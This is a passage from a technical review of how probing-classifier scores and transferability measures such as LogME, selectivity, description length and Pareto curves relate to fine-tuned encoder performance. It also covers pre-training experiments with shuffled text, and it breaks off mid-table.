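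Probe scores that reflect general quality help a developer choose between encoders only if the encoders differ in quality. Those in Liang and colleagues' study did, and some systems scored barely higher than a report written from the wrong patient's scan. Pruksachatkun and colleagues' correlations came largely from models that intermediate training had damaged. The 32 models in the BLiMP study were mostly competent at English grammar. In all three studies, the correlation depends on which models the researchers included, so a developer comparing five good encoders should expect a lower correlation than a study that includes bad encoders.

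The number of models affects how certain each result is, but probably not its direction. If the cases were independent, the interval for the structural probe on BLiMP would end at 0.57 and the interval for the lowest main imaging correlation would begin at about 0.6, so chance would be unlikely to explain the gap. But with only five independent encoders, the imaging study's interval would reach down to about 0.1 and overlap the structural probe's.

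Text researchers have paid less attention to another difference, how the probe reads the vectors. A SentEval probe gets one vector per sentence, while a fine-tuned encoder can use the vectors of all the tokens. In the GLUE study, the probes used only the first token's vector. A probe that reads every token in order, as the location probe did for scans, might improve some of the weak results for text, but none of the linguistic studies described here tested this.

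No single difference explains all the results, since the studies vary in all these respects at once. A better test would keep the encoders and downstream tasks fixed and change only the probe, comparing a general linguistic probe with one built on the same labels as the task.

Some recent work matches the probe more closely to the result it is meant to predict. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) describes predictors that use a language model's internal vectors for a prompt to estimate the probability that the model will answer it correctly. The simplest version fits a linear regression at each layer and averages the estimates. The training labels record whether the model succeeded, rather than a linguistic property. A predictor fitted this closely to one model may not work for another. Luo and colleagues do not yet regard their own predictor of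 fine-tuning results as universal across model families, because its measurements from short trial runs depend on how the particular model learns.

### Scores computed from the target task's own labels

A developer with a labelled target task can also skip the linguistic probes and measure how well an encoder's frozen vectors fit the task's labels. Researchers call this transferability estimation. The most studied method for text is LogME, which the 2021 paper *LogME* introduced mainly for image models.

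The obvious approach would be to train a linear classifier on the target labels and use its accuracy. On a small dataset, that can mislead. RTE has 2,490 training examples, and a classifier on 768-number vectors has enough weights to fit a good deal of noise. LogME instead averages over all possible weights. Let *F* be the frozen vectors of the *n* examples, *y* their labels and *w* the weights of a linear map from one to the other. The score is

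$$\text{LogME} = \frac{1}{n}\log \int p(y \mid F, w)\,p(w)\,dw$$

The integral is larger when plausible weights generally make the observed labels likely than when only a few finely adjusted ones do. The method assumes that the weights and errors are normally distributed, which makes the calculation fast, and sets their variances to the values that fit best. It doesn't require fine-tuning any of the candidates.

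In a 2021 study, researchers applied LogME to eight popular language models and seven GLUE tasks, using fine-tuned accuracies that Hugging Face had published. LogME ranked the models in exactly the order of their accuracies on three of the seven tasks.

In *Evidence > Intuition* (2022), Bassignana, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They tested seven encoders, including BERT, RoBERTa and versions trained on scientific, medical or Twitter text, on ten tasks such as topic classification, inference and named-entity recognition. They varied whether the encoder stayed frozen and how they formed the input vectors, which gave 32 combinations of task and setting. LogME correlated positively with the final score in 30 of them.

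Bassignana and colleagues also report that the encoder with the higher LogME score is the better choice 71% of the time, which corresponds to a weighted Kendall's tau of 0.41. Tau exceeded 0.41 in 20 of the 32 combinations, so 71% is a minimum for those 20 rather than an average over all 32. LogME was right less often in the other 12.

Their comparison of frozen and fine-tuned encoders is useful because nothing else differs. With the encoder frozen and the marker token's vector as input, the correlation was above 0.95 on five of six classification tasks. After full fine-tuning, it was above 0.6 on five of the six. The researchers attribute the drop to changes in the vectors during fine-tuning, which a score based on the original vectors does not account for. Any probe of a frozen encoder has the same limitation, which is another reason to expect a correlation below 0.9 when developers train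 the encoder itself.

Fine-tuning can also leave little difference between encoders for a probe score to predict. On a dependency-labelling task, where the correlation between probe scores and task results dropped a lot, all the fine-tuned encoders scored between 93% and 95%.

Twelve practitioners who ranked the same encoders by judgement did worse than LogME. Their rankings correlated negatively with the results three times as often as LogME's, even though they could look up the models' documentation. LEEP, another score from computer vision, did poorly on these language tasks in preliminary tests, so LogME's success doesn't extend to every label-based method.

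Unlike a general probing suite, LogME needs no regression, and therefore no collection of fine-tuned models to fit one. It also doesn't require deciding which linguistic properties matter for a task. But LogME must encode and score each new dataset separately, whereas a suite produces one set of scores per encoder that can be reused for later tasks. LogME also ranks encoders without predicting their accuracy.

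None of these studies tested LogME and a linguistic suite on the same encoders and tasks, so the evidence that label-based scores predict better is indirect. Label-based scores are still the more sensible choice for a developer who has labels, because they measure fit to the actual task. Bassignana and colleagues advise keeping a longer shortlist when the task differs greatly from the encoder's pre-training text and needs a lot of fine-tuning, because the ranking is least certain then.

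## What a probe score measures in theory

A probe's accuracy depends on the encoder, the classifier and the dataset together, although the comparisons so far treat it as a property of the encoder alone. Under a fairly mild assumption, all encoders hold the same amount of information about a sentence, so a probe can only measure how easy that information is to extract from each one. The information that a small classifier can easily extract may not be what matters after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes the vectors.

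### Where a high score can come from

In part-of-speech tagging, a common probing task, the probe gets the vector of one word and predicts whether the word is a noun, a verb or something else. High accuracy could mean that the vector reflects the word's role in that sentence. But the vector may only identify the word, and the probe may have learned from its training data that *table* is usually a noun. On some datasets, that is enough for high accuracy. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) gave each word the tag it most often has in the training data, without using an encoder. This was right for 86% of English test words, and for 72% to 87% across five languages.

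### Control tasks and selectivity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how much a probe can learn by itself by giving it a second task with arbitrary labels. The control task for part-of-speech tagging uses the same sentences and 45 tags, but assigns each word a random tag that stays the same in every sentence, so *table* might always be an adverb. No encoder can have learned these tags in pre-training, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

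They tested ELMo, a 2018 encoder with two recurrent layers on top of context-free word vectors. On the first recurrent layer, a linear probe tagged 97.2% of words correctly, and a probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units tagged 97.3%. On the random tags, the linear probe reached 71.2% and the larger one 92.8%. Selectivity is therefore 26.0 for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one. The larger probe has over a million weights, against about 46,000 for the linear one, and can memorise a tag for nearly every word. It could therefore reach 97.3% even if the vectors did little more than identify words. Drastically shrinking the hidden layer raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, did not help.

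Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. With the linear probe, ELMo's first layer has higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may be higher on the first layer only because words are easier to identify from it.

The second layer's advantage comes entirely from a lower score on the random tags, 65.2% instead of 71.2%. So selectivity gives higher scores to vectors from which words are hard to identify, which may be a mistake when the goal is to predict usefulness. In the 2018 comparison by Conneau and colleagues, the word content task was the best predictor of transfer results.

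Other researchers have questioned what control accuracy measures. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that memorising words is part of knowing a language, so a good probe should not have to be bad at it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe in the study, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The likely explanation is that the encoder also contributes to control accuracy, since a probe can memorise a tag for each word only if the words have distinguishable vectors.

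The control task has limited use for SentEval because it relies on the same words appearing in training and testing. In SentEval's tense and number tasks, the word forms that determine the label in training do not appear in testing. Memorising them would therefore not help the probe, though the other verbs in a sentence can still reveal its tense.

Selectivity is still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents it as the answer to overly powerful probes. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to look for benchmark questions in a model's training data, adds a second control: the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets of questions it compares. SentEval's nearest equivalent to this control is the classifier that uses only which words occur in the text.

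### Why the amount of information cannot rank encoders

Many people describe probing as finding out how much an encoder "knows" about a property. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues took this literally and showed that it leads to an odd conclusion. Let *T* be the label, *S* the sentence and *R* the full sequence of vectors that the encoder computes from it. The entropy *H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing anything, which is 1 bit for a balanced two-way task such as tense. Mutual information is the part of that uncertainty that the vectors remove:

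$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

Their argument has three premises:

1. Probing is an attempt to estimate *I*(*T*;*R*).
2. The encoder computes *R* from the sentence alone. It cannot add information about the label that the sentence lacks, so *I*(*T*;*R*) is at most *I*(*T*;*S*).
3. No two sentences have the same vectors. In principle, then, one could work back from the vectors to the sentence, and *I*(*T*;*R*) is at least *I*(*T*;*S*).

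Together, the second and third premises give

$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;R) \ge I(T;S)$$

so the two quantities are equal. The same holds for every encoder that satisfies the third premise, including one with random weights. Such encoders cannot differ in how much information they contain about tense, only in how hard it is to get out. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, compare this to an intercepted message in code, which contains the enemy's plan even if nobody can read it.

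Probes do score differently on different encoders, of course. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) cites a breakdown by Zhu and Rudzicz from 2020 that explains where the difference comes from. A probe's average loss, in bits per label, is

$$\text{loss} = H(T) - I(T;R) + \text{probe error}$$

where the last term measures how far the probe's predicted probabilities are from the best possible ones. *H*(*T*) depends only on the task. If *I*(*T*;*R*) is also the same for all encoders, any difference in loss must come from the probe error.

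Probes can fail to extract all the information in an encoder's vectors, as they did in Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues' own experiments. To estimate the information itself, they trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best. On part-of-speech tags, multilingual BERT did better than fastText, a set of context-free word vectors, in only five of 11 languages. In Turkish, the BERT probe left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about each word's tag, and the fastText probe left only 0.23. The true uncertainty cannot be lower for fastText, because a fastText vector depends only on the word, and BERT's vectors also determine which word it is. The BERT probes had therefore missed some of the information.

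### Whether encoders really lose nothing

The third premise now has better support than it had in 2020. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that decoder-only language models almost surely give different texts different final vectors, both at random initialization and after any finite number of training steps. It also reports billions of comparisons on six models, none of which found two texts that shared a vector. The proof does not cover BERT-style encoders, and storing numbers at low precision can break the guarantee. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) builds on the result and treats computing the text efficiently from its vectors as the remaining difficulty.

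Some of the representations that SentEval tests discard word order. For example, an average of context-free word vectors is the same for "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog". No probe can tell from such an average whether two words have been swapped, so these vectors contain less information relevant to the bigram shift task than BERT's do. Differences in information can therefore explain some of the score gaps between older sentence encoders, but they probably don't explain gaps between two modern encoders when the probe has access to all their token vectors.

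### Measuring ease by description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease as the number of bits needed to send a task's labels to someone who already has the vectors. In their online code, the sender and the receiver divide the dataset into blocks of growing size. The sender transmits the first block of labels without any model, which takes log₂ *K* bits per label for *K* classes. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits, so good predictions make it cheap. They retrain after each block. The total length is

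$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{m-1} \; \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(y_j \mid x_j)$$

where *m* is the number of blocks, $t_i$ is the number of labels sent by the end of block *i*, and $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on them.

Suppose two encoders, A and B, are probed on a two-class task with 800 labels. The table gives the geometric mean of the probabilities that the probe assigns to the correct labels, and the code length of each block.

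| Labels sent | Probe trained on | A: probability, bits | B: probability, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | nothing | 0.50, 100 | 0.50, 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 labels | 0.80, 32 | 0.55, 86 |
| 201–400 | 200 labels | 0.90, 30 | 0.70, 103 |
| 401–800 | 400 labels | 0.95, 30 | 0.97, 18 |
| Total | | 192 | 307 |

Encoder B is better if judged only by the last probe, but encoder A has a much shorter code because its probe learns the task from fewer examples.

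Voita and Titov found cases with ELMo where accuracy was misleading or unstable but description length was not. On ELMo's context-free layer, their probe scored 96.3% on Hewitt and Liang's random tags and 93.7% on the real ones, yet the description length was far greater for the random tags, at 302 kilobits against 173. Which of the two recurrent layers scored higher on the real tags depended on the random seed. The first led by 97.48% to 97.31% with one seed, and the second led by 97.48% to 97.38% with another. Their description lengths stayed well apart, at 96 kilobits for the first layer and 115 for the second.

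On the same corpus, ELMo's first layer scores better on description length and its second on selectivity. The rankings differ because any regularity that makes the labels easy to learn, including word identity, shortens the description length, while selectivity subtracts the benefit of word identity.

Voita and Titov also used a second code, which transmits the probe's weights along with the labels, so a probe that needs large or precise weights makes the code longer. The two codes show the same broad pattern but do not always give the same ranking, although Voita and Titov say that they agree. For named entities and for relations between entities, the code with weights is shorter for ELMo's first layer than for its second, while the second layer has higher accuracy and a shorter online code. On coreference, the code with weights is slightly shorter for an untrained second layer than for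 the trained one (54.3 against 56.8 kilobits).

A more basic objection is that description length depends on how much data the researcher uses. In the example above, encoding each further label would take 0.074 bits with A and 0.044 with B. After about 3,800 more labels, B would have the shorter total code, even if neither probe improved further. Whitney and colleagues show that a ranking by accuracy can also reverse as the dataset grows. In their example, one representation is the correct label with some random errors, and the other is raw data from which the label follows exactly by a hidden rule. The noisy label gives higher accuracy on a small dataset, because finding the rule takes many examples, but the raw data gives higher accuracy on a large one.

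"Evaluating Representations by the Complexity of Learning Low-Loss Predictors" proposes fixing a target loss and measuring either the number of examples needed to reach it or the total loss above it, in bits, as the training set grows. This suits a developer who knows roughly how good a classifier has to be. A fixed dataset size is still reasonable if it matches the amount of labelled data the developer will have.

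### Accuracy against complexity

*Pareto Probing* still uses accuracy as its measure, but reports it for probes of varying complexity. For each representation, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues trained dozens of probes and kept those that no other probe beat on both accuracy and simplicity. These probes form a curve, and the area under it gives the representation a single score. The researchers measured complexity in several ways, including the rank of a linear probe's weight matrix, the total size of its weights (the nuclear norm), and how well the probe could memorise training data with shuffled labels.

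These curves can cross, so the best representation depends on how complex the probe may be. On English part-of-speech tagging, with complexity measured by the nuclear norm, one-hot vectors did best with the simplest probes, and ALBERT did best once the probes could be more complex. One-hot vectors identify each word but don't encode its context. A researcher who tests only one kind of probe sees one point on each curve and could conclude that either representation is better.

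How encoders compare also depends on how complexity is defined. On the same task, multilingual BERT has a larger area than RoBERTa with the nuclear norm (0.91 against 0.87) but a marginally smaller one with rank (0.80 against 0.81). The nuclear norm is also sensitive to the length of an encoder's vectors, which is a weakness when comparing encoders. If the vectors were all ten times as long, a linear probe could make the same predictions with weights a tenth of the size. It would then count as ten times simpler by the nuclear norm, though its rank would be the same.

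Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues conclude that part-of-speech tagging is too easy to separate good encoders from simple word vectors, and they recommend full dependency parsing instead. With complexity measured by memorisation, the area for English parsing was 0.57 for BERT and 0.40 for fastText, whereas for part-of-speech tagging it was 0.79 and 0.75. But in Marathi, which had the smallest dataset of the five languages, fastText was slightly ahead on parsing, with 0.27 against 0.25.

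Neither this study nor Voita and Titov's tested whether its measure predicts fine-tuned scores better than plain accuracy does. The argument for both measures is that they describe representations better, but this does not guarantee that they predict those scores better.

### Subtracting an untrained baseline

Researchers who prefer plain accuracy can run the same probe on the trained encoder and on a copy with random weights. The classifier's own contribution should be about the same in both cases, so subtracting the random copy's score from the trained encoder's should remove most of it.

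Hewitt and Liang's results allow a check. The table gives their accuracies for part-of-speech tags and for finding the word that each word depends on. Their untrained version of ELMo keeps the trained word vectors but passes them through a recurrent network with random weights. The simple probe is linear for tags and bilinear (the equivalent for pairs of words) for dependencies. The larger probe has a hidden layer of 1,000 units.

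| Representation | Tags: simple probe | Tags: larger probe | Dependencies: simple probe | Dependencies: larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 96.3 | 97.1 | 79.9 | 86.5 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 97.3 | 89.7 | 92.5 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 97.0 | 84.5 | 89.5 |

For tags, subtracting the untrained network's score removes too much. With the larger probe, the subtraction gives a gain from training of 0.2 points in the first layer and a loss of 0.1 points in the second. Memorisation by the classifier helps the untrained baseline more than the trained encoder, because words are easier to identify from untrained vectors. On random tags, the linear probe reaches 75.7% with the untrained network and 65.2% with ELMo's second layer.

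The reply works better for dependencies, where memorising words helps less. Both probes rank the three representations in the same order, but the size of the gain depends on the probe. The first layer scores 9.8 points higher than the untrained network with the simple probe and 6.0 points higher with the larger one.

Voita and Titov's data also support the reply, at least on the direction of the difference. Both trained ELMo layers had higher accuracy than their untrained counterparts on all seven edge-probing tasks. For the first layer, the gap ranged from 1.5 points for named entities to 8.8 for labelling phrases. A small gap near the top of the scale can still be a large improvement. On part-of-speech tags, accuracy rose by 2.1 points, from 95.7% to 97.8%, which halved the errors, and the untrained layer's online code was 53% longer than the trained layer's. The gap also depends on how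 much data the probe learns from. Hewitt and Liang cite a 2018 study by Zhang and Bowman in which untrained networks almost matched trained ones on tagging, but fell further behind when the probes had less training data.

The choice of baseline also matters when comparing encoders. Subtracting the same baseline from every encoder's score does not change their order or the fit of a linear regression, since the constant term absorbs it. Only a separate baseline for each encoder, made by randomising that encoder's own weights, can change the result. In the GLUE regression by Zhu and colleagues, such baselines would have removed the part of each probe accuracy that comes from the encoder's design rather than its training. At the first layer, that part may be most of the accuracy. Untrained baselines do not control for general differences in vector quality between trained models. The control probe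 in the BLiMP study by Agarwal and colleagues is meant to do that.

### Predicting the vectors from linguistic properties

Probe accuracies on two properties are hard to compare because the tasks differ in difficulty and number of classes. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem with an encoding probe, a linear regression that predicts a model's vectors from known properties of the words instead of the reverse. They fit it with all the properties and record the share of the variation in the vectors that it fails to explain. Then they leave out one group of properties and fit it again. If the unexplained share rises from 40% to 45% without the syntactic properties and to 60% without the lexical ones, the syntactic properties explain 5 percentage points of the variation that the other properties don't, and the lexical properties explain 20.

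For BERT, leaving out lexical information (fastText vectors) did more damage than leaving out syntax, but each contributed something the other could not replace. This is evidence against the idea that probes find syntax in BERT only because certain words tend to have certain roles. The evidence is weakened by the fact that the syntactic group includes a word's position in the sentence and the sentence's length. BERT adds a position vector to every token it reads, so part of the "syntactic" contribution could be position alone.

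The encoding probe shows most clearly that information can be readable from a representation yet make up a negligible part of it. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned wav2vec2, a speech model, to identify speakers. An ordinary probe could still recover speech sounds from the model's top layers with better than baseline accuracy. Yet removing the phonetic properties from the encoding probe hardly changed the result, while removing speaker identity left nearly all the variation unexplained.

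A property's measured contribution depends on how richly the researcher describes that property. When Shen and colleagues compressed the lexical vectors from 100 numbers to 25 in a test on wav2vec2, the lexicon kept only about 57% of its contribution. They therefore trust comparisons of one property across models more than comparisons of different properties within a model. The share of variation a property explains also does not measure its usefulness, because a downstream classifier can rely on a small but consistent difference between vectors. The study does not relate its measure to downstream scores.

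### Ease for a probe and ease for fine-tuning

Ease of extraction should matter after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained weights and tends to pick up first whatever already predicts the labels with little adjustment. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) report that they could predict whether a fine-tuned model relies on a property from how easily a probe can extract it after pre-training and how much evidence for it the fine-tuning data contains. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the finding to fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

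However, fine-tuning can rearrange the vectors, while a probe has to use them as they are. Suppose a sentence is in the past tense when exactly one of two numbers in its vector is positive. No linear probe can separate the tenses well, because the tense depends on both signs together. Fine-tuning could change an earlier layer so that a single number indicates the tense. A property that looks hard to extract may then be easy for the fine-tuned model to use. This may partly explain why LogME predicted final scores less well when Bassignana and colleagues fine-tuned the encoders.

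The amount of fine-tuning data should also matter. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses description length to work out which feature of the data a learner should prefer at each dataset size. Suppose a crude cue takes 50 bits to learn and then needs another 0.5 bits per label, while a subtle property takes 500 bits and then needs 0.1 per label. The crude cue gives the shorter total up to 1,125 labels, after which the subtle property does. A better encoder could lower the 500 bits, which would matter a lot with 1,000 examples and hardly at all with 100,000, and GLUE includes tasks of both sizes.

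By this reasoning, probes should predict fine-tuned scores best on small tasks. The GLUE regression showed the opposite, but this could be due to noisy scores on the small tasks and the gap between model families on QQP.

It would be more direct to measure how easy the task is for the learner that the developer will actually use. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that online coding suits fine-tuning well, because it depends only on how the learner performs as data accumulates and doesn't require counting the network's parameters. One could fine-tune the encoder on growing portions of the target data and add up the bits. With Voita and Titov's block sizes, the training portions add up to about the size of the full dataset, so the measurement would take roughly as much computing as an ordinary fine-tuning run and lose the main advantage of probing.

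## Experiments that change how the encoder was pre-trained

Ready-made encoders differ in design, training text, vocabulary and size, so a correlation between their probe and downstream scores can come from any of these differences. A pre-training experiment avoids this problem by training several encoders that differ in one respect, such as the amount of text, and measuring their probe and downstream scores. If the downstream scores change while the probe scores stay level, the probes do not measure whatever made the difference. If both change together, that is weaker evidence that the probes do measure it, because one change in training can affect the two scores separately. This may have happened when Zhu and colleagues trained encoders further on scrambled text.

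In most of these experiments, probing scores do not rise and fall with scores on downstream tasks. The main exceptions are scores on a few probing tasks that test whether the words of a sentence fit together.

### Probe scores level off early

In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) varied the amount of pre-training text. They compared 12 RoBERTa models pre-trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion words of Wikipedia and self-published books, three for each amount. They also included the standard RoBERTa-base, pre-trained on about 30 billion words, and three copies with random weights. They measured edge-probing performance and description length on the same ten tasks, accuracy on BLiMP, and fine-tuned scores on five SuperGLUE tasks.

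The researchers rescaled each edge-probing task so that the worst model scored 0 and the best scored 1, then fitted an S-shaped curve to the average. On this curve, 90% of the gain comes before 20 million words of pre-training text, and little is left after 100 million. Syntactic tasks reach 90% of their gain at about 10 million words, while semantic tasks still improve slightly after 100 million. Description length follows a similar curve. On BLiMP, models trained on 100 million words come within 9 points of human accuracy, and more text adds only 6 points.

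SuperGLUE scores rise much later. On most of the five tasks, they improve fastest beyond 1 billion words of pre-training data, and only one task shows any sign of levelling off at 30 billion.

The figure of 20 million is interpolated, since no model was trained on that amount of text. Unlike the other models, the standard RoBERTa was trained partly on news and web pages. Neither problem is large enough to explain a gap of two orders of magnitude between the probes and SuperGLUE.

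### Why a saturated probe cannot separate encoders

Suppose four encoders differ only in the amount of text they learned from, and have these scores:

| Words of text | Tense probe | Downstream score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 90.0 | 55 |
| 100 million | 95.0 | 58 |
| 1 billion | 95.5 | 62 |
| 30 billion | 95.6 | 72 |

The probe ranks all four encoders correctly, but only if its scores are exact. With 10,000 test sentences, a score near 95.5% has a standard error of 0.2 points, so sampling error could easily reverse the order of the last two. The probe is worse at forecasting than at ranking, since a straight line through the first two encoders predicts 58.4 for the last one, almost 14 points too low. A curve through all four would help little, because at its steep end an error of 0.1 points in the probe score changes the forecast by ten points.

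Modern encoders all learn from trillions of tokens, and at that scale probe scores barely change with more pre-training data. This makes it very hard to use the scores to choose an encoder.

Scores on one edge-probing task did not level off early. The task uses Winograd sentences, in which a reader needs everyday knowledge to tell what a pronoun refers to, as in "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him." Its score rose substantially only between 1 billion and 30 billion words of pre-training text, as SuperGLUE scores did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that commonsense knowledge may explain much of the late improvement on SuperGLUE. Their evidence for this is a single noisy task, which the probes mostly failed to learn in the description-length experiment. If they are right, a suite for modern encoders needs to test world knowledge, which SentEval's probing tasks were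 not designed to do.

A benchmark's average score can also level off while scores on some of its test sets are still far from the maximum. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) tracks a small GPT-2 model as it trains on 10 billion tokens of web text. The model learned some of BLiMP's 67 sets very well but ended significantly below chance on others. On one of those, accuracy rose early in training and then gradually fell. Sets like these could still distinguish between strong models, although nobody has shown that they predict downstream scores.

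### How long downstream scores keep rising

Zhang and colleagues expected SuperGLUE scores to keep improving with 10 to 100 times more text. *UltraBERT* found a limit to such gains, although on different downstream tasks. For encoders with 150 million and 1.3 billion weights, GLUE and SQuAD 2.0 scores levelled off at 1 to 2 trillion tokens. Retrieval scores on BEIR did not improve significantly after the first checkpoint, at 275 billion tokens. Downstream scores therefore also saturate, but after thousands of times more text than the edge probe scores did.

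The SuperGLUE result conflicts with a 2020 study of T5, a Google model that treats every task as turning one text into another. The T5 models did about as well when trained on 500 million words as on 34 billion. They all trained for the same number of steps, so those with less text went through it many times, while the smaller RoBERTa models stopped training early. Longer training may therefore explain part of the apparent benefit of more text. Either way, the probe scores in the RoBERTa experiment had levelled off while the SuperGLUE scores had not.

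*UltraBERT*'s experiments also found that hiding more words in pre-training can help one downstream task and harm another. Increasing the share of hidden words from 6% to 30% lowered the GLUE average from 89.5 to 88.3, and increasing it from 30% to 50% raised the BEIR score from 44.2 to 45.0. GLUE and BEIR therefore rank these encoders in opposite orders, so no single probe average can predict both rankings.

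### Encoders trained on shuffled sentences

In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) removed word order from pre-training. They trained RoBERTa-base on books and Wikipedia after shuffling every sentence so that no word kept its original position. Other versions kept runs of two, three or four words together. As a baseline, they replaced the corpus with words drawn at random according to their frequency, which also destroys information about which words occur together. They fine-tuned and probed the models on ordinary sentences.

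The table compares three of these encoders. The untrained probes test whether the encoder gives a higher probability to the correct form of a hidden word, such as a singular or plural verb. As with BLiMP, they need no classifier, and guessing yields about 50%.

| Test | Natural text | Shuffled sentences | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fine-tuned:** MNLI (inference) | 86.1 | 82.6 | 71.9 |
| QNLI (question answering) | 92.5 | 89.1 | 66.9 |
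| SST-2 (sentiment) | 93.8 | 90.4 | 83.2 |
| RTE (inference) | 73.6 | 68.5 | 53.7 |
| PAWS (paraphrases with swapped words) | 94.5 | 89.7 | 58.6 |
| **Trained probes:** dependency links | 87.0 | 79.4 | 80.1 |
| Tense | 87.8 | 87.9 | 68.5 |
| Tree depth | 36.0 | 40.2 | 32.5 |
| Bigram shift | 81.8 | 58.4 | 57.4 |
| Coordination inversion | 70.9 | 57.0 | 56.3 |
| **Untrained probes:** verb agreement past a distracting noun | 91.2 | 59.0 | 65.4 |
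| Verb agreement in nonsense sentences | 68.7 | 68.1 | 60.9 |
| Constructed minimal pairs | 88.1 | 70.7 | 50.1 |

Shuffling lowered scores by only 3.3 points on average over the tasks scored by accuracy, and by 0.3 points or less on QQP. Even on PAWS, which tests whether a model can detect when swapping words has changed a sentence's meaning, the drop was under five points. Scores on CoLA, the acceptability task, varied too much between training runs for a firm conclusion.

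An encoder that never saw normal word order in pre-training could still do well on a task, either because the task doesn't require word order or because the encoder learns to use it during fine-tuning. To distinguish these explanations, Sinha and colleagues shuffled the fine-tuning sentences too and evaluated on normal ones. Accuracy fell only slightly on QQP and QNLI, so those tasks depend little on word order. It fell much more on RTE, CoLA and PAWS, which suggests that the encoders had learned to use word order when fine-tuned on normal sentences. In both cases, a good GLUE score is weak evidence that an encoder learned syntax in pre-training.

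### Trained probes as detectors of missing syntax

The dependency probe recovered 80.1% of the links from the encoder pre-trained on random words instead of real sentences. Pre-training on natural text raised this by only seven points. The probe was trained on almost 40,000 parsed sentences, and the encoder's vectors still carried information about each word and its position. A probe can therefore learn to find many of the links itself, so a fairly high score does not show that the encoder has learned any syntax.

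The tense probe scored the same whether the encoder was pre-trained on natural or shuffled text. A past-tense verb form is recognisable wherever it stands, and shuffled sentences still contain information about which words go together. Bigram shift and coordination inversion also use trained probes, but shuffling lowered their scores by 23 and 14 points. The effect of shuffling depends on whether the probing task can be solved from the words alone.

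The encoder pre-trained on natural text had the lowest SentEval average of the five, although it had the highest fine-tuned scores on most tasks. The averages, calculated from the published scores, are 68.5% for natural text, 69.0% for fully shuffled sentences, and 72.1%, 69.5% and 71.6% for the encoders whose training text kept runs of two, three and four words together.

The reversal comes from sentence length and word content, two tasks on which the natural encoder did poorly. Without them, the natural encoder leads the fully shuffled encoder by 71.8% to 67.2% and also beats the other three. The choice of layer may partly explain the reversal too. The researchers probed only the last layer, which masked language modelling adapts to predicting hidden words. In a later study, a BERT model scored 96.0% on sentence length at its best layer, compared with 78.9% for the natural encoder here.

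Shuffling caused a large loss on two of the three untrained probes. On verb agreement past a distracting noun, accuracy dropped from 91.2% to 59.0%. On the nonsense sentences, the shuffled encoder lost almost nothing, but the natural encoder was also weak there, and the results varied by more than ten points between test conditions or runs. An untrained probe is better at detecting missing grammar because it can't learn what the encoder lacks from training examples.

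### What the shuffling left in place

The shuffled encoders still had some access to word order. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, point out that the words were shuffled before RoBERTa's tokenizer cut them into pieces. The pieces of a long word therefore stayed in their normal order, and the encoder could learn from them that neighbouring positions belong together. Short sentences also kept some of their original word pairs by chance.

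The researchers trained a linear classifier on the shuffled encoder's vectors to tell which of two words comes first in a normal sentence. With 10,000 training examples, it was right 72% of the time, against 80% for the natural encoder and 50% for one without position information. This shows that the vectors record word position, which they could do without reflecting any knowledge of English word order.

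On their harder downstream tasks, shuffling lowered scores by an average of only 1.75 points for COPA and MultiRC, but by 8.1 points for the others. The score on ReCoRD, a reading comprehension task, fell from 73.5 to 61.1, and accuracy on WinoGrande, a large collection of Winograd-style problems, fell from 62.9% to 55.7%. The builders of both datasets had removed examples that a model could solve from superficial cues. A probe of word order could therefore be nearly useless for predicting QQP scores and still help predict ReCoRD scores.

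### Changing the pre-training task

In *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn*, Alajrami and Aletras (2022) kept BERT's design and training text fixed and changed the pre-training task. Two of their five tasks, predicting hidden words and detecting words that have been moved or replaced, draw on knowledge of language. The other three make little sense linguistically. In one, the model predicts only the first character of a hidden word. In another, it predicts the remainder when the sum of the word's character codes is divided by five. In the last, it predicts a label assigned at random to each hidden word, so there is nothing to learn.

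The table gives GLUE averages after fine-tuning and probe accuracies at the best layer. The probe averages cover nine SentEval tasks and are calculated from the published scores.

| Pre-training task | GLUE | Probe average | Odd man out | Bigram shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden words | 79.8 | 76.4 | 61.7 | 86.5 |
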